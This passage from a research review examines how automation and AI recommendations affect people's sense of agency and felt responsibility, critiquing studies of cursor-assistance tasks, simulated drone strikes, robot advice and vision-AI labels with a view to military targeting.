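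Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, examined a finer range of assistance in two experiments, each with 30 people. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably and changed width. Without telling them, the computer shrank their mistakes:

visible error = (1 − *a*) × actual error

Here *a* is the level of automation. If the joystick put the cursor 100 pixels from the centre, the participant saw it 67 pixels away at 33% automation and 10 pixels away at 90%. At 100%, the cursor stayed on the centre whatever the participant did. Some trials used negative values of *a*, which made mistakes look bigger. After each trial of about 17 seconds, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had had over the cursor and how well they had performed.

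People felt more in control at 33% automation than without assistance. Their ratings of control did not differ reliably from the unassisted ratings at 66%, 80%, 85% or 90%, and were lower at 95% and 100%. They rated their performance higher than without assistance at every level of automation, including 100%, when the joystick no longer did anything.

Ueda and colleagues suggest that letting operators contribute a little may be enough to maintain their sense of agency. In their experiment, participants steered throughout, and 90% automation meant that the computer hid most of their error, not that it made nine decisions out of ten. The conclusion may therefore not apply to an officer who personally assesses one target in ten and accepts the other nine from a list, which is a very different task.

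How much control people felt also didn't reliably reflect how well they were steering. In Ueda and colleagues' examples, the participant's own joystick movements strayed further from the target as assistance increased. If the assistance had suddenly failed at 90%, this participant would have been well off course, although people at that level felt about as much in control as they did without help. This matters because, as Ueda and colleagues explain, engineers care about the sense of agency partly because they hope it will keep operators ready to take over when automation fails.

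Other researchers have found that assistance can strengthen the sense of agency. Wen, Yamashita and Asama, in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had people steer a moving dot into a square with the left and right arrow keys. As Ueda and colleagues describe the task, the computer in one condition prevented the dot from moving away from the square. Participants felt more in control in this condition than when every key press took effect, even though the computer blocked some of their commands. A 2017 experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura found the same increase when participants knew about the assistance.

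These results make sense if people judge their control partly by whether they succeed. Assistance improves the result, which people take as evidence of control, but it also loosens the match between what they do and what they see, which counts against it. A small mismatch is hard to notice, so success counts for more. Once the cursor plainly moves by itself, the mismatch outweighs the success. Ueda and colleagues use the cue integration account to explain their turning point this way. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the reliability of either cue, so they have not tested it.

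One prediction is that help should increase the sense of agency most when a task is hard to control unaided. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* summarises research that fits this, in which people reported more agency when a robot's help improved their control of a system with unpredictable delays or other disturbances. Some researchers think the benefit may not occur when users already feel firmly in control. Timing also matters. In a tapping task, assistance that arrived at about the moment people would normally have reacted made them faster without significantly reducing their sense of agency.

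In all these tasks, people can see at once whether they have succeeded. An officer can often see on a sensor feed that a bomb has hit the building, but not whether the man inside was a fighter. A run of accurate hits might therefore strengthen the officer's sense of agency, even though it isn't evidence that the targets were right.

### Prompts and mental workload

Some software tells people when to act rather than helping with the movement. In *Human-machine sense of agency*, Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021) compared three conditions, in which participants pressed a key when they decided to, pressed it when the computer told them to, or watched the computer press it virtually. A tone followed 500 to 1,500 ms later, and participants reproduced the length of the gap. At the same time, they had to remember either two or eight letters.

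Binding was strongest with the least automation and the lightest memory load. The condition where the computer pressed the key has the same weakness as the fully automatic autopilot, because the participant performed no action. Comparing deciding with responding to a warning is more informative because the participant pressed the key in both conditions.

The effect of memory load is evidence against the idea that attention explains binding, but does not refute it. If busy people miss some of the passing time, remembering eight letters should have made the gaps seem shorter and the binding stronger, but Zanatto and colleagues found the opposite. Their method of measuring the gaps weakens this evidence. Participants presumably still had the letters in mind while they reproduced each gap, so they may have missed as much time then as they did the first time, and the two errors would roughly cancel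 out.

If the finding applies outside the laboratory, a heavy workload could weaken an officer's sense of agency even when the software does no more than before. Armed forces adopt targeting software partly to process more targets in less time. The software's effect on an officer may therefore depend on whether commanders use the time saved to let the officer look longer at each nomination or to send more nominations.

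### When a machine picks the action

Software that proposes a target is more like someone giving an instruction than like a helpful mouse pointer. In *When robots tell you what to do* (2019), Zeynep Barlas compared instructions from a person and a humanoid robot. Participants pressed keys that they chose themselves or that the person or robot chose for them. Binding and ratings of control were lower for instructed presses than for free ones, and about the same whether the instruction came from the person or the robot. This suggests that a loss of agency does not require a human authority. But it mattered little which key people pressed, and neither instructor had any real power over them, so the result doesn't show that a robot's instruction to harm someone would feel like the same instruction from an officer.

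*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of human-machine interaction, attributes such losses to lower involvement. When people have fewer alternatives to choose from, they are less invested in the action and feel less agency over it. On this view, the sense of agency should weaken as machines make more of the decisions.

Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, found almost the reverse. Their participants saw a cloud of moving dots, some of which drifted together to the left or the right, and pressed an arrow key to avoid them. Participants picked the direction themselves on free-choice trials, while on forced-choice trials the computer picked it and they had to press the corresponding key. A sound followed 250, 750 or 1,250 ms later. The analysis covered 34 people, who each completed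 432 trials.

Participants underestimated the delay by an average of 137 ms when they chose and 151 ms when the computer chose, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The difference was larger and clearly significant on trials where the computer did not display its confidence in its answer (121 ms and 156 ms). A larger underestimate is usually interpreted as a stronger sense of agency, which would mean that people felt more agency when the computer decided. An earlier experiment from the same research programme, *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), also found a stronger sense of agency when participants were not free to choose the direction.

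The computer's reliability also mattered. In some blocks the computer was worse at the task than the participants, and in others it was about as good or better. Participants underestimated the delay by 159 ms with the least reliable computer and by 127 ms with the most reliable. Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people put more effort into a task when they cannot depend on the machine, and that effort strengthens the sense of agency.

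Neither effort nor distraction easily explains the other result. Following the computer's choice should take less effort than making one's own, yet binding was stronger when people followed it. Distraction should have shortened people's estimates on free trials, but those estimates were longer.

One possible explanation is that half the free choices were hard, and participants got only about two-thirds of those right. Someone who is guessing may feel little agency over the result, and a computer's answer could relieve that uncertainty. In Barlas's task, there was no right answer to find, so people had nothing to gain from the instruction. Assessing a blurred image of a vehicle is more like the dot task, because it has a right answer. But the autopilot task also had right and wrong answers, and there the computer's decisions went with longer estimates. Experiments have therefore produced conflicting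 results on whether a machine's choice weakens the feeling of agency, even when the person performs the final key press.

### Giving an instruction to a computer

An officer who approves a target gives an instruction that other people or machines carry out. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* describes two online experiments. In the second, with 47 people in the analysis, participants tried to win points by moving a character left or right. In the specific condition, they pressed an arrow key, the computer spoke the same direction aloud, and the character moved that way. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

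Participants estimated either the gap between their key press and the computer's voice or the gap between the voice and the movement. After adjusting for gap length, the researchers found average errors of −42 ms for the first and +31 ms for the second. They conclude that people felt agency over the computer's response but not over the movement that followed. Whether the instruction was specific made no difference to these estimates. The first experiment, with 35 people and a less meaningful task, gave a similar pattern.

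The data do not fully support this conclusion. People usually perceive a gap as shorter when it begins with their own movement, but the second gap ran from one machine event to another, so it was always likely to seem longer. To test whether people feel agency over the final outcome, the researchers could have asked participants to estimate the time from their key press to the character's movement.

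Another problem is that the researchers used a regression to remove the effect of the gap's length, then tested whether the remaining errors differed from zero. In an ordinary regression, the remaining errors average zero across all the data. If the regression covered both gaps, as it seems to have done, a negative average for one gap would make the other's average positive, even if people had strongly compressed both. The results show that people perceived the two gaps differently, but not that binding was absent from the second. However, the researchers report that the unadjusted errors in the first experiment followed a similar pattern.

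The ratings are easier to interpret. When participants were asked how much they had caused the character to move, they mostly said they had caused it if they had chosen the direction. They mostly said they had not if the computer had chosen it, even though their pressing the space bar still made the character move. Their judgement of agency apparently depended on choosing what would happen, not only on triggering it.

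An officer who approves a nomination falls between these two conditions. The officer knows which target the instruction concerns, unlike someone who presses the space bar, but did not come up with it, unlike someone who presses an arrow. Neither experiment had the computer propose a direction for the participant to accept or refuse.

People's sense of agency may also depend on what the machine does between the instruction and the outcome. Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016), in *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, taught people that each of two finger movements produced a particular tone. Later, their movement also triggered a robot hand, which moved either the same finger or a different one. Binding was stronger for the expected tone than for the unexpected one, but only when the robot had moved the matching finger. The researchers suggest that people track each step on the way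 to an outcome, so an unexpected step weakens their sense of agency even if the outcome is the one they expected. An officer who expects one weapon and sees the system assign another might therefore feel less agency over the strike, although the experiment tested only finger movements and tones.

### Overseers with only one option

*Don't blame me*, the 2026 study of people overseeing a simulated drone, examined how responsible people feel when a machine leaves them little to decide. The 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone in flight. Something went wrong in each video, and participants had up to seven seconds to select an action or reject all of them. The AI left them six, four, two or one action to choose from, depending on their group. The last flight always ended in a crash, after which participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible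 for the crash of the drone."

People with one selectable action felt less responsible, and less like the cause of the crash, than those with two, four or six. The other three groups did not differ reliably from each other, so going from six options to two did not detectably reduce either feeling. Having one option also improved decisions, because the AI always left the correct action available in the first nine flights. Accuracy did not differ reliably between two, four and six options.

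In the last flight, participants with two or more options felt more responsible for the crash, although nobody in any group could have prevented it. The researchers had arranged for every action to lead to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one bad outcome, and rejecting all the actions could not save the drone either. The appearance of a choice therefore raised felt responsibility, which undermines the researchers' conclusion that participants felt morally responsible only when they had a meaningful choice.

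Participants could not have known this in advance, and most had seen their choices make a difference in earlier flights, so it was reasonable for them to think that a better choice would have saved the drone. The researchers warn that designers might be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", options that make no real difference. But their data support a more worrying conclusion, that adding a single plausible but useless option might be enough to make overseers feel responsible for outcomes they cannot change.

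The word "only" is also too strong, since the one-option group felt less responsible than the others but may still have felt some responsibility. The question did not mention morality, so a participant might agree with "I was responsible for the crash" just because they thought they had caused it.

The groups' earlier experiences may also have contributed to the difference. People with one option would have seen nearly every previous flight end safely, as long as they pressed the button that the AI had left them. When the drone crashed even though they had done the same as before, the obvious conclusion was that the AI had failed. People with more options had made mistakes on earlier flights, so they had more reason to suspect that they had made another. To separate the effect of earlier experience from that of the number of options, the researchers would need to give every group the same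 record of successes and crashes.

It is unclear whether the one-option group shifted responsibility to the AI. According to the abstract, judgements of the AI's responsibility did not differ between the groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups. Judgements of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

An officer who rejects a proposed target normally prevents the strike, whereas participants in the final flight could not save the drone by rejecting the last action. In this respect, the officer has a more meaningful choice, even though an approval screen with one target and a reject button may look like the one-option condition. Participants rejected all actions in fewer than 2% of decisions, which was sensible when doing nothing could not help, so this does not show that officers would be equally reluctant to reject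 a target. Time pressure, poor information or a superior who expects approvals could still leave an officer with only a pseudo-choice.

### Messages, confidence displays and other remedies

Several researchers have tried to restore operators' sense of agency by changing what the machine shows them. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues used an aircraft supervision task to test messages that announced what the system was about to do, because they thought people can feel some agency over an event if they know about it beforehand. In two experiments in 2018, the messages improved people's performance and their acceptance of the system. Vantrepotte and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, add that the operators' sense of agency also improved.

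Such a message gives an operator no new power over the system. It could increase real control if it arrived early enough for the operator to spot and stop a mistake. If the operator can only read it and watch, it may make the automation more acceptable without making it easier to correct.

In a 2022 experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues, participants who saw the computer's confidence in its answer had a stronger sense of agency, were surer of the decisions and performed better. They also viewed the system more favourably.

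The results of the 2023 follow-up are less clear. According to its abstract, participants had a stronger sense of agency with the system that displayed its confidence, but the results section reports no significant overall effect of the display on binding. The effect depended on the computer's reliability. When the display was on, participants underestimated the delay by 184 ms with the least reliable computer and 121 ms with the most reliable. When it was off, the computer's reliability made no clear difference.

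In these experiments, the free-choice trials with the display come closest to a suggestion that leaves people real options. The display showed the computer's confidence in each direction, and the participant decided. The reported averages imply that people underestimated the delay by about 153 ms on these trials, compared with 121 ms on free-choice trials without the display, although the researchers do not report a test of this difference. Accuracy on free-choice trials rose from 79% to 82% with the display, but the improvement was significant only with the most reliable computer. This is modest evidence of better actual control, since people made more correct decisions while remaining free to disagree.

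Participants rated the most reliable computer as more useful than the least reliable one, with averages of 67 and 45, but binding was strongest with the least reliable. If binding measures agency, people preferred the system that gave them less of it. Operators' satisfaction with a system is therefore not a sign that they feel in control of it. Designers also need aims beyond strengthening the sense of agency, since they could apparently do that by making the computer less reliable.

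Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked people to press a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. On 86% of trials, the circle stopped automatically, whatever they did. Participants knew that this would happen on some trials. On half of the automatic trials, the circle briefly turned white when they pressed the key. Participants reported more agency over stopping the circle when it turned white, even though neither the color change nor the key press affected where it stopped.

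A targeting interface could have the same effect unintentionally. If a target's outline changes colour as soon as the officer presses "approve", the officer may feel a stronger sense of agency over the strike without understanding the target any better. The colour change isn't necessarily deceptive, since it could usefully confirm that the system had registered the command. But the stronger feeling would not be evidence that the officer had more control.

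The researchers who studied instructions to a computer doubt that people will instinctively feel responsible, so they propose adding "friction", such as a step that makes users stop and consider their responsibility before the computer acts. They did not test this idea. A trial would need to measure whether people who had to pause rejected more of the computer's mistakes and whether they felt more responsible afterwards.

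## Simulated attacks with AI advice

An officer who considers an AI target nomination is taking a machine's advice about whether to kill. The experiments with orders or automation did not combine machine advice with a decision to hurt someone, and few others have. In two studies from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, participants felt less responsible for their decisions when a computer helped, although they still felt largely responsible. Only one of them measured intentional binding, which did not detectably change. Other researchers have tested whether advice changes people's decisions to shoot or launch a missile, with widely varying results, but they did not measure the sense of agency.

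### The drone task

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, asked 31 Belgian cadets to play drone operators. The cadets, 24 men and seven women, were in their third or fourth year and knew some of the law of armed conflict. They looked at a grid of 2,500 cells representing a radar display. A hundred light grey cells each marked a group of ten allied soldiers, and on two-thirds of trials a white cell marked an enemy. The cadets pressed one key to attack and another to hold fire.

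An enemy left alive would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy, but it could also kill allies within five cells. The risk was 50% for allies one cell away and fell by ten percentage points with each further cell, to 10% at five cells. In the "moral" trials, 10, 20 or 30 allies stood within this range, all at the same distance. In the other trials, either there was no enemy or no ally was close enough to be in danger, so the right answer was obvious.

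Each cadet completed three blocks of 45 trials, with a different level of assistance in each:

- At the lowest level, clicking on the enemy drew a blue boundary around the danger zone.
- At the next level, a scale from yellow to red also showed how costly an attack was likely to be.
- At the highest level, a recommendation of "yes" or "no" replaced the scale.

The recommendation followed a simple rule, which the researchers did not explain to the cadets:

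expected loss from attacking = number of allies at risk × probability of death

If 20 allies stood two cells from the enemy, where the risk was 40%, an attack would kill 20 × 0.4 = 8 of them on average. Holding fire would cost five lives, so the system recommended "no". If the same 20 stood four cells away, the expected loss was 20 × 0.2 = 4, and the system recommended "yes". The moral trials covered every combination of number and risk:

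| Allies at risk | 50% risk | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 (tie) | 4 (yes) | 3 (yes) | 2 (yes) | 1 (yes) |
| 20 | 10 (no) | 8 (no) | 6 (no) | 4 (yes) | 2 (yes) |
| 30 | 15 (no) | 12 (no) | 9 (no) | 6 (no) | 3 (yes) |

The system therefore recommended attacking in seven of the 15 moral trials and holding fire in seven, with one tie. This balance undermines one of the study's tests. Salatino and colleagues predicted that cadets would attack more often with more assistance, because they would feel less responsible, but found no significant effect of assistance on the attack rate (p = 0.07). Even complete deference would have left the attack rate roughly unchanged, since cadets attacked on 54% of moral trials overall and a cadet who obeyed every recommendation would have attacked on 47% or 53%, depending on the tie.

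The share of trials on which the cadets chose the option with the lower expected loss is more informative. They did so on 84% of moral trials and 99% of the others. Across all trials, they did so 94.1% of the time at the lowest level of assistance, 92.6% with the risk scale and 95.8% with a recommendation. Only the difference between the scale and the recommendation was significant. The cadets made very few errors on the other trials, so most of this difference probably came from the moral ones, where it would amount to about one and a half better decisions out of 15.

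The advice helped a little. Because the system always recommended the option with the lower expected loss, the study could not show whether cadets would also follow bad advice.

### Lower ratings, unchanged binding

At the end of each block, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 ("not responsible at all") to 100 ("entirely responsible"). The average was 84 at the lowest level of assistance, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with a recommendation. Ratings were significantly lower with either kind of extra assistance than at the lowest level, but the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was not quite significant (p = 0.065).

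To measure binding, the researchers had the cadets confirm each decision with a second key press. A tone followed after 200, 500 or 800 ms, and the cadets estimated the gap. The level of assistance had no detectable effect on these estimates (p = 0.495).

The drop from 84 to 59 looks steeper than it is because the scale runs from −100 to 100. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the ratings are 92, 86 and 79. In the second coercion experiment by Caspar and colleagues, orders lowered felt responsibility from 87 to 35. Advice therefore seems to reduce felt responsibility far less than orders do, though the comparison is rough because people may use a scale with negative numbers differently.

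Salatino and colleagues suggest that ratings and binding reflect different processes, and that their three levels of assistance may have been too similar to affect binding. The study could also have missed a real effect. The researchers recruited enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect, but later coercion experiments found average differences of only about 20 ms, and the effect of advice might be even smaller. A p-value of 0.495 doesn't show that binding stayed the same, and the researchers report no Bayes factor that would support that conclusion.

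The ratings also have problems. The cadets answered the same question after each of three blocks with visibly different amounts of help, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers expected. Salatino and colleagues also do not report whether they varied the order of the blocks. If everyone began with the least assistance, the ratings might have fallen for other reasons, such as boredom.

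But the cadets may have been right to claim less responsibility, because at the higher levels the system did part of the work of deciding. About half of the drop came with the risk scale, which made no recommendation. Apparently, the system only had to calculate the risk for the cadets to feel less responsible.

If this is right, there was no strong reason for binding to change. The cadets could always press either key, even with assistance. The tone followed a key press that confirmed a decision they had already made. It gave no information about the attack, and the cadets never saw what their attacks did. They could therefore have felt that they shared the decision without feeling any less that they caused the tone. This also fits Kong's prediction about AI suggestions, although the cadets rated their responsibility rather than their agency over the decision.

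Salatino and colleagues regard the binding result as inconsistent with the autopilot experiment by Berberian and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because the cadets' delays were no longer than 800 ms, and automation also had no reliable effect at 750 ms in the autopilot experiment.

The paper concludes that advice from an autonomous system affects the sense of agency. Its data support the narrower claim that such advice makes people feel less responsible.

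### Weaker binding in the hard cases

Binding did differ between the kinds of trial. It averaged 147 ms when an attack carried no risk, 146 ms when there was no enemy, and 119 ms in the moral trials. Salatino and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because in an earlier experiment Moretto and colleagues had found a stronger sense of agency in a moral context.

The researchers offer two explanations. The cadets may have distanced themselves from attacks that could kill allies, since people tend to claim more credit for good outcomes than for bad ones. Or young cadets may have a weak sense of agency in general, as an earlier Belgian study suggested. The second explanation cannot account for the result, because the same cadets showed stronger binding in the other trials.

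A programming flaw could also have produced the difference. Each block contained equal numbers of 200, 500 and 800 ms delays, but the program did not spread them equally across the three kinds of trial. The researchers calculated binding by subtracting each estimate from 500 ms, the average delay in the block. If the moral trials contained more long delays, the cadets would have given longer estimates and binding would have seemed weaker. Replacing one 200 ms delay with an 800 ms delay raises the average delay across 15 trials by 40 ms, so a small imbalance could account for much of the 27 ms difference.

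Such imbalances should mostly have cancelled out across the 31 cadets if each had a new random order. But if the program started from the same random seed every time, all of them would have had the same imbalance. Salatino and colleagues say that the finding needs further study. The flaw does not affect the comparison between levels of assistance, because every block contained each delay equally often.

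If the finding is real, it counts against the idea that an absorbing decision makes the time after it seem shorter. The cadets spent an average of 4.6 seconds on moral trials and less than three on the others, but gave longer estimates on the moral trials. However, they may have stopped thinking about the decision by the time they confirmed it.

It would also mean that people feel the least agency in the hardest cases. But a grid of grey squares is a poor test of how people experience killing. The researchers acknowledge that the display was schematic and did not show the victims as individuals, and that the cadets never learned how many had died.

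### Fifteen seconds or four

In a later study from the same group, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) added outcomes and time pressure. They tested 36 cadets and officers, again as drone operators, in scenarios that now included civilians and infrastructure as well as enemies and allies. Participants had 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation that appeared after they had reviewed the scenario. After each decision, they saw a picture of a good or bad outcome and rated how responsible they felt.

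| Condition | Average rating (−100 to 100) | Converted to 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 | 87.6 |
| With AI | 69.1 | 84.6 |
| 15 seconds | 73.3 | 86.6 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 | 85.4 |

Both differences were statistically significant but small. The effect of time pressure was clearest in the moral trials, where the average rating fell from 73.8 to 70.3.

AI advice lowered the ratings by 6 points in the later study, compared with 25 points between the lowest and highest levels of assistance in the 2023 pilot. One reason may be that participants in the later study could form their own view before they saw the recommendation, which might have helped them feel that the decision was theirs. They also rated each decision separately, so they had less opportunity to compare a block of assisted decisions with an unassisted one. The studies differed in too many other ways to tell which of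 these differences mattered.

Participants gave their ratings after seeing the outcome, which could have influenced the ratings. Someone who has just seen a picture of a disaster may be more eager to share responsibility than someone whose attack went well. Salatino and colleagues do not report separate results for good and bad outcomes.

The effect of time pressure, like the effect of assistance in the pilot, may reflect accurate reports by participants, since someone with four seconds has less opportunity to weigh a decision than someone with fifteen. Even the 15-second condition, which the researchers treat as low time pressure, was shorter than the 20 seconds or so that one of Abraham's sources described spending on each target.

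The researchers interpret the lower responsibility ratings under time pressure as evidence that haste makes people rely too much on automated advice. But these ratings do not measure how much someone relied on advice, and the scenario is the only factor they report as affecting the attack rate. Participants attacked on 96% of trials where an attack was clearly justified, 60% of moral trials and 2% of trials where it was clearly wrong. The researchers did not measure binding, so the study cannot clarify the split found in the pilot.

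Other evidence on haste and reliance is mixed. Salatino and colleagues cite an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with the help of automated advice. Participants noticed fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. By contrast, *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about another simulated drone task, reports that time pressure did not increase reliance on bad advice. Military cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position, and the AI was sometimes obviously wrong. They made wrong and morally questionable choices more often when the AI recommended them than when they decided without it.

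Felt responsibility again fell when participants worked with the AI, especially under high time pressure. But when the AI made a mistake, participants seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility, and it no longer fell. This suggests that working with the AI had not made them generally indifferent. Those who rejected a bad recommendation had made the decision themselves, and those who followed one may have realised that they should have known better. In either case, the mistake had to be noticeable, so an officer who approves a plausible but wrong nomination would have no such reason to feel more responsible.

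The preprint and the 2025 paper may describe the same people, so they should probably not count as independent evidence. In both studies, cadets and officers played drone operators with and without AI, under high and low time pressure. The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions* lists 15 scenarios with a clear case for attacking, 15 with a clear case against and 15 moral ones, the same numbers as in each set of blocks in the 2025 study. However, the 2025 paper does not mention wrong advice, so there may have been two experiments.

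According to the supplement, military experts also helped select the scenarios. Five officers assessed 128 situations and judged 55 of them morally demanding. Five other officers said whether they would attack in each of those 55, and the researchers chose 15 in which at least one would. The officers chose to attack only 20% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign of hesitation. If that figure refers to the chosen 15, exactly one officer in five would have attacked in each. Participants in the 2025 study attacked on 60% of moral trials. If they saw the same scenarios, they chose to attack three times as often as the officers, which would be more worrying than a difference of a few points on a responsibility scale.

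### Does feeling less responsible change the decision?

A modest drop in felt responsibility would matter a great deal if it made people approve attacks more carelessly. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call this worry "moral buffering" in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*. People may rely on a machine, often without realising it, because sharing responsibility with it protects them from guilt if the decision turns out badly. They might then follow a recommendation they would otherwise question.

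For this to happen, advice must make people feel less responsible, and feeling less responsible must make their decisions worse. The Belgian studies provide some evidence for the first step but hardly any for the second. In the pilot, the cadets felt least responsible and decided most accurately when they had a recommendation. The advice was accurate, so the cadets may still have been careless, but the result shows that people can feel less responsible without making worse decisions.

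The preprint seems to fit the theory even less well. If participants accepted bad advice because they felt less responsible, their ratings should have been low when the advice was bad, but those were the trials on which ratings recovered. This is not decisive, because participants who rejected the bad advice may have raised the average. A proper test would compare the ratings of participants who followed the bad advice with the ratings of those who did not.

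Even a clear correlation between relying on AI advice and feeling less responsible would not show that one caused the other. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, note that people often delegate self-interested decisions to others to reduce their own moral responsibility. An officer who dreads a decision might rely on a recommendation for the same reason. Greater reliance and lower felt responsibility would then both come from a wish to avoid the burden.

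A stronger experiment would vary how responsible people feel while giving everyone the same advice. For instance, researchers could tell half the participants that they will have to explain each decision to a superior, and see whether they approve fewer wrong recommendations than the other half. Expecting to explain their decisions could also make people work harder for the sake of their reputation, so the researchers would need to measure felt responsibility as well as choices.

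### Random advice about whom to kill

Advice can strongly affect decisions to kill even when nobody has shown that it affects the sense of agency. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people perform a simulated drone task with a robot that gave random advice. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

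In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images of possible destinations for 650 ms each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, and the robot agreed or disagreed. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They never found out whether they had been right.

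| Result | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Random advice is most harmful when it contradicts people who are usually right. If someone identifies 72% of targets correctly, a robot that disagrees at random will be right in only 28% of the disagreements. Participants did not know the advice was random, but the robot had told them it could make mistakes.

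The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, people were just as ready to follow advice from a projected robot as from one in the room. In the second, they changed their identification in 68% of disagreements with a humanoid that talked and gestured, and in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. This is relevant to targeting software, which usually presents its results as boxes and labels.

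Holbrook and colleagues did not measure agency or felt responsibility, and their results can be explained without a loss of either. Participants who considered the robot more intelligent were more likely to change their minds. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at an average of 3.8 out of 5, and their own at 2.9. Those who changed their answers had also been less sure of them at first, with average confidence of about 50%, compared with about 66% among those who didn't. Someone who doubts their own memory and believes that an adviser is better at the task has a good reason to follow the advice, but the participants were wrong to trust the robot's competence without evidence.

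They also still seemed to care about the consequences. People who had first identified civilians were less likely to reverse their decision than those who had first identified enemies, which suggests that participants were still reluctant to kill.

Participants could not check the advice, because the symbol had gone and nothing in the image showed whether it was right. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend to model how armed forces identify targets. An officer who can look at the imagery again may resist wrong recommendations more often. But where the imagery cannot show whether someone is a fighter, the officer could depend on the system nearly as much as the participants depended on the robot.

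### Labels on a gunner's screen

Dobos and colleagues found that AI had no significant influence when participants could see the scene for themselves. They tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, who played gunners protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person approached. They could shoot the person by clicking a mouse, but their orders required them to identify hostile intent first. The researchers added labels to some clips to imitate object-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy significantly affected how often the trainees made the correct decision.

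*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the same experiments. After a first round with 54 trainees, the researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred the footage for a second round with 27 others. Correct decisions fell from 78% to 69%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

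The second round had only 27 people, so it provides weak evidence that labels don't matter in poor visibility. For blurred clips of a person in military clothing with a rifle, the researchers estimated with a model that trainees decided correctly 87% of the time with wrong labels, 90% with correct labels and 70% with none. If real, the 17-point difference between wrong labels and no labels would be important, but also odd, since wrong information would be better than none. Perhaps any label drew the trainees' attention to what the person was holding, but the difference could equally be chance.

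The trainees also could not always rely on their own eyesight. When a person in military clothing held a camera instead of a rifle and the labels were wrong, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 32% in clear footage and 20% in blurred footage. The correct decision was to hold fire, so most trainees would have shot someone who posed no threat. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think the camera's unusual shape misled the trainees.

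This complicates the researchers' explanation that the trainees disregarded the labels because they were confident in what they saw. If they were confident, they were often wrong, and paying attention to a correct label could have prevented a wrongful killing. However, the model estimates one effect of labels across all the clips in a series, so it could have missed a benefit limited to the clips with a camera.

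Dobos and colleagues also suggest that the trainees distrusted the labels because the researchers had warned them about errors. That may have contributed, but people followed Holbrook's robot even though it also told them it was fallible. The evidence people had probably matters more. The trainees could watch the person while they decided, and the labels only named objects. Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory, and the robot told them outright whether it disagreed with them.

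Military training or knowledge of AI could also have made the trainees less susceptible. Defense One (2026) describes a study in which cadets at West Point were less than half as likely as the general public to trust a mistaken AI. The cadets also scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. The study is a reason to be cautious about applying Holbrook's figures to soldiers, though it does not show that knowledge of AI protected the cadets, since they differ from the public in many other ways.

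The Australian reports include no measure of agency or felt responsibility. The trainees might have felt less responsible when labels were on the screen but still made the same decisions, as the Belgian cadets largely did.

### Three months with a robot adviser

All these participants first used their AI system in the experiment, whereas an officer might work with the same software for months. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months in a simulated command centre with an adviser. The adviser was a robot with a human-like face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Both kinds of adviser helped with the same tasks, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

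The cadets then considered a hypothetical war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians would die. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers (about six million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (about four million). They first chose alone. Their adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and they chose again. Finally, the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

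About half the cadets changed their choice after the first recommendation: 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a person. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite recommendation. Tossell and colleagues found no significant difference between the robot and the human adviser, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the advice. No comparison group made three choices without advice, and some people may change their answer when asked again. Every cadet also received the recommendations in the same order. The second one matched the direction most of them already favoured, which may be why it was so effective. By the end, about two-thirds of the cadets had kept or returned to their original choice, and nearly all the rest had become more protective of civilians.

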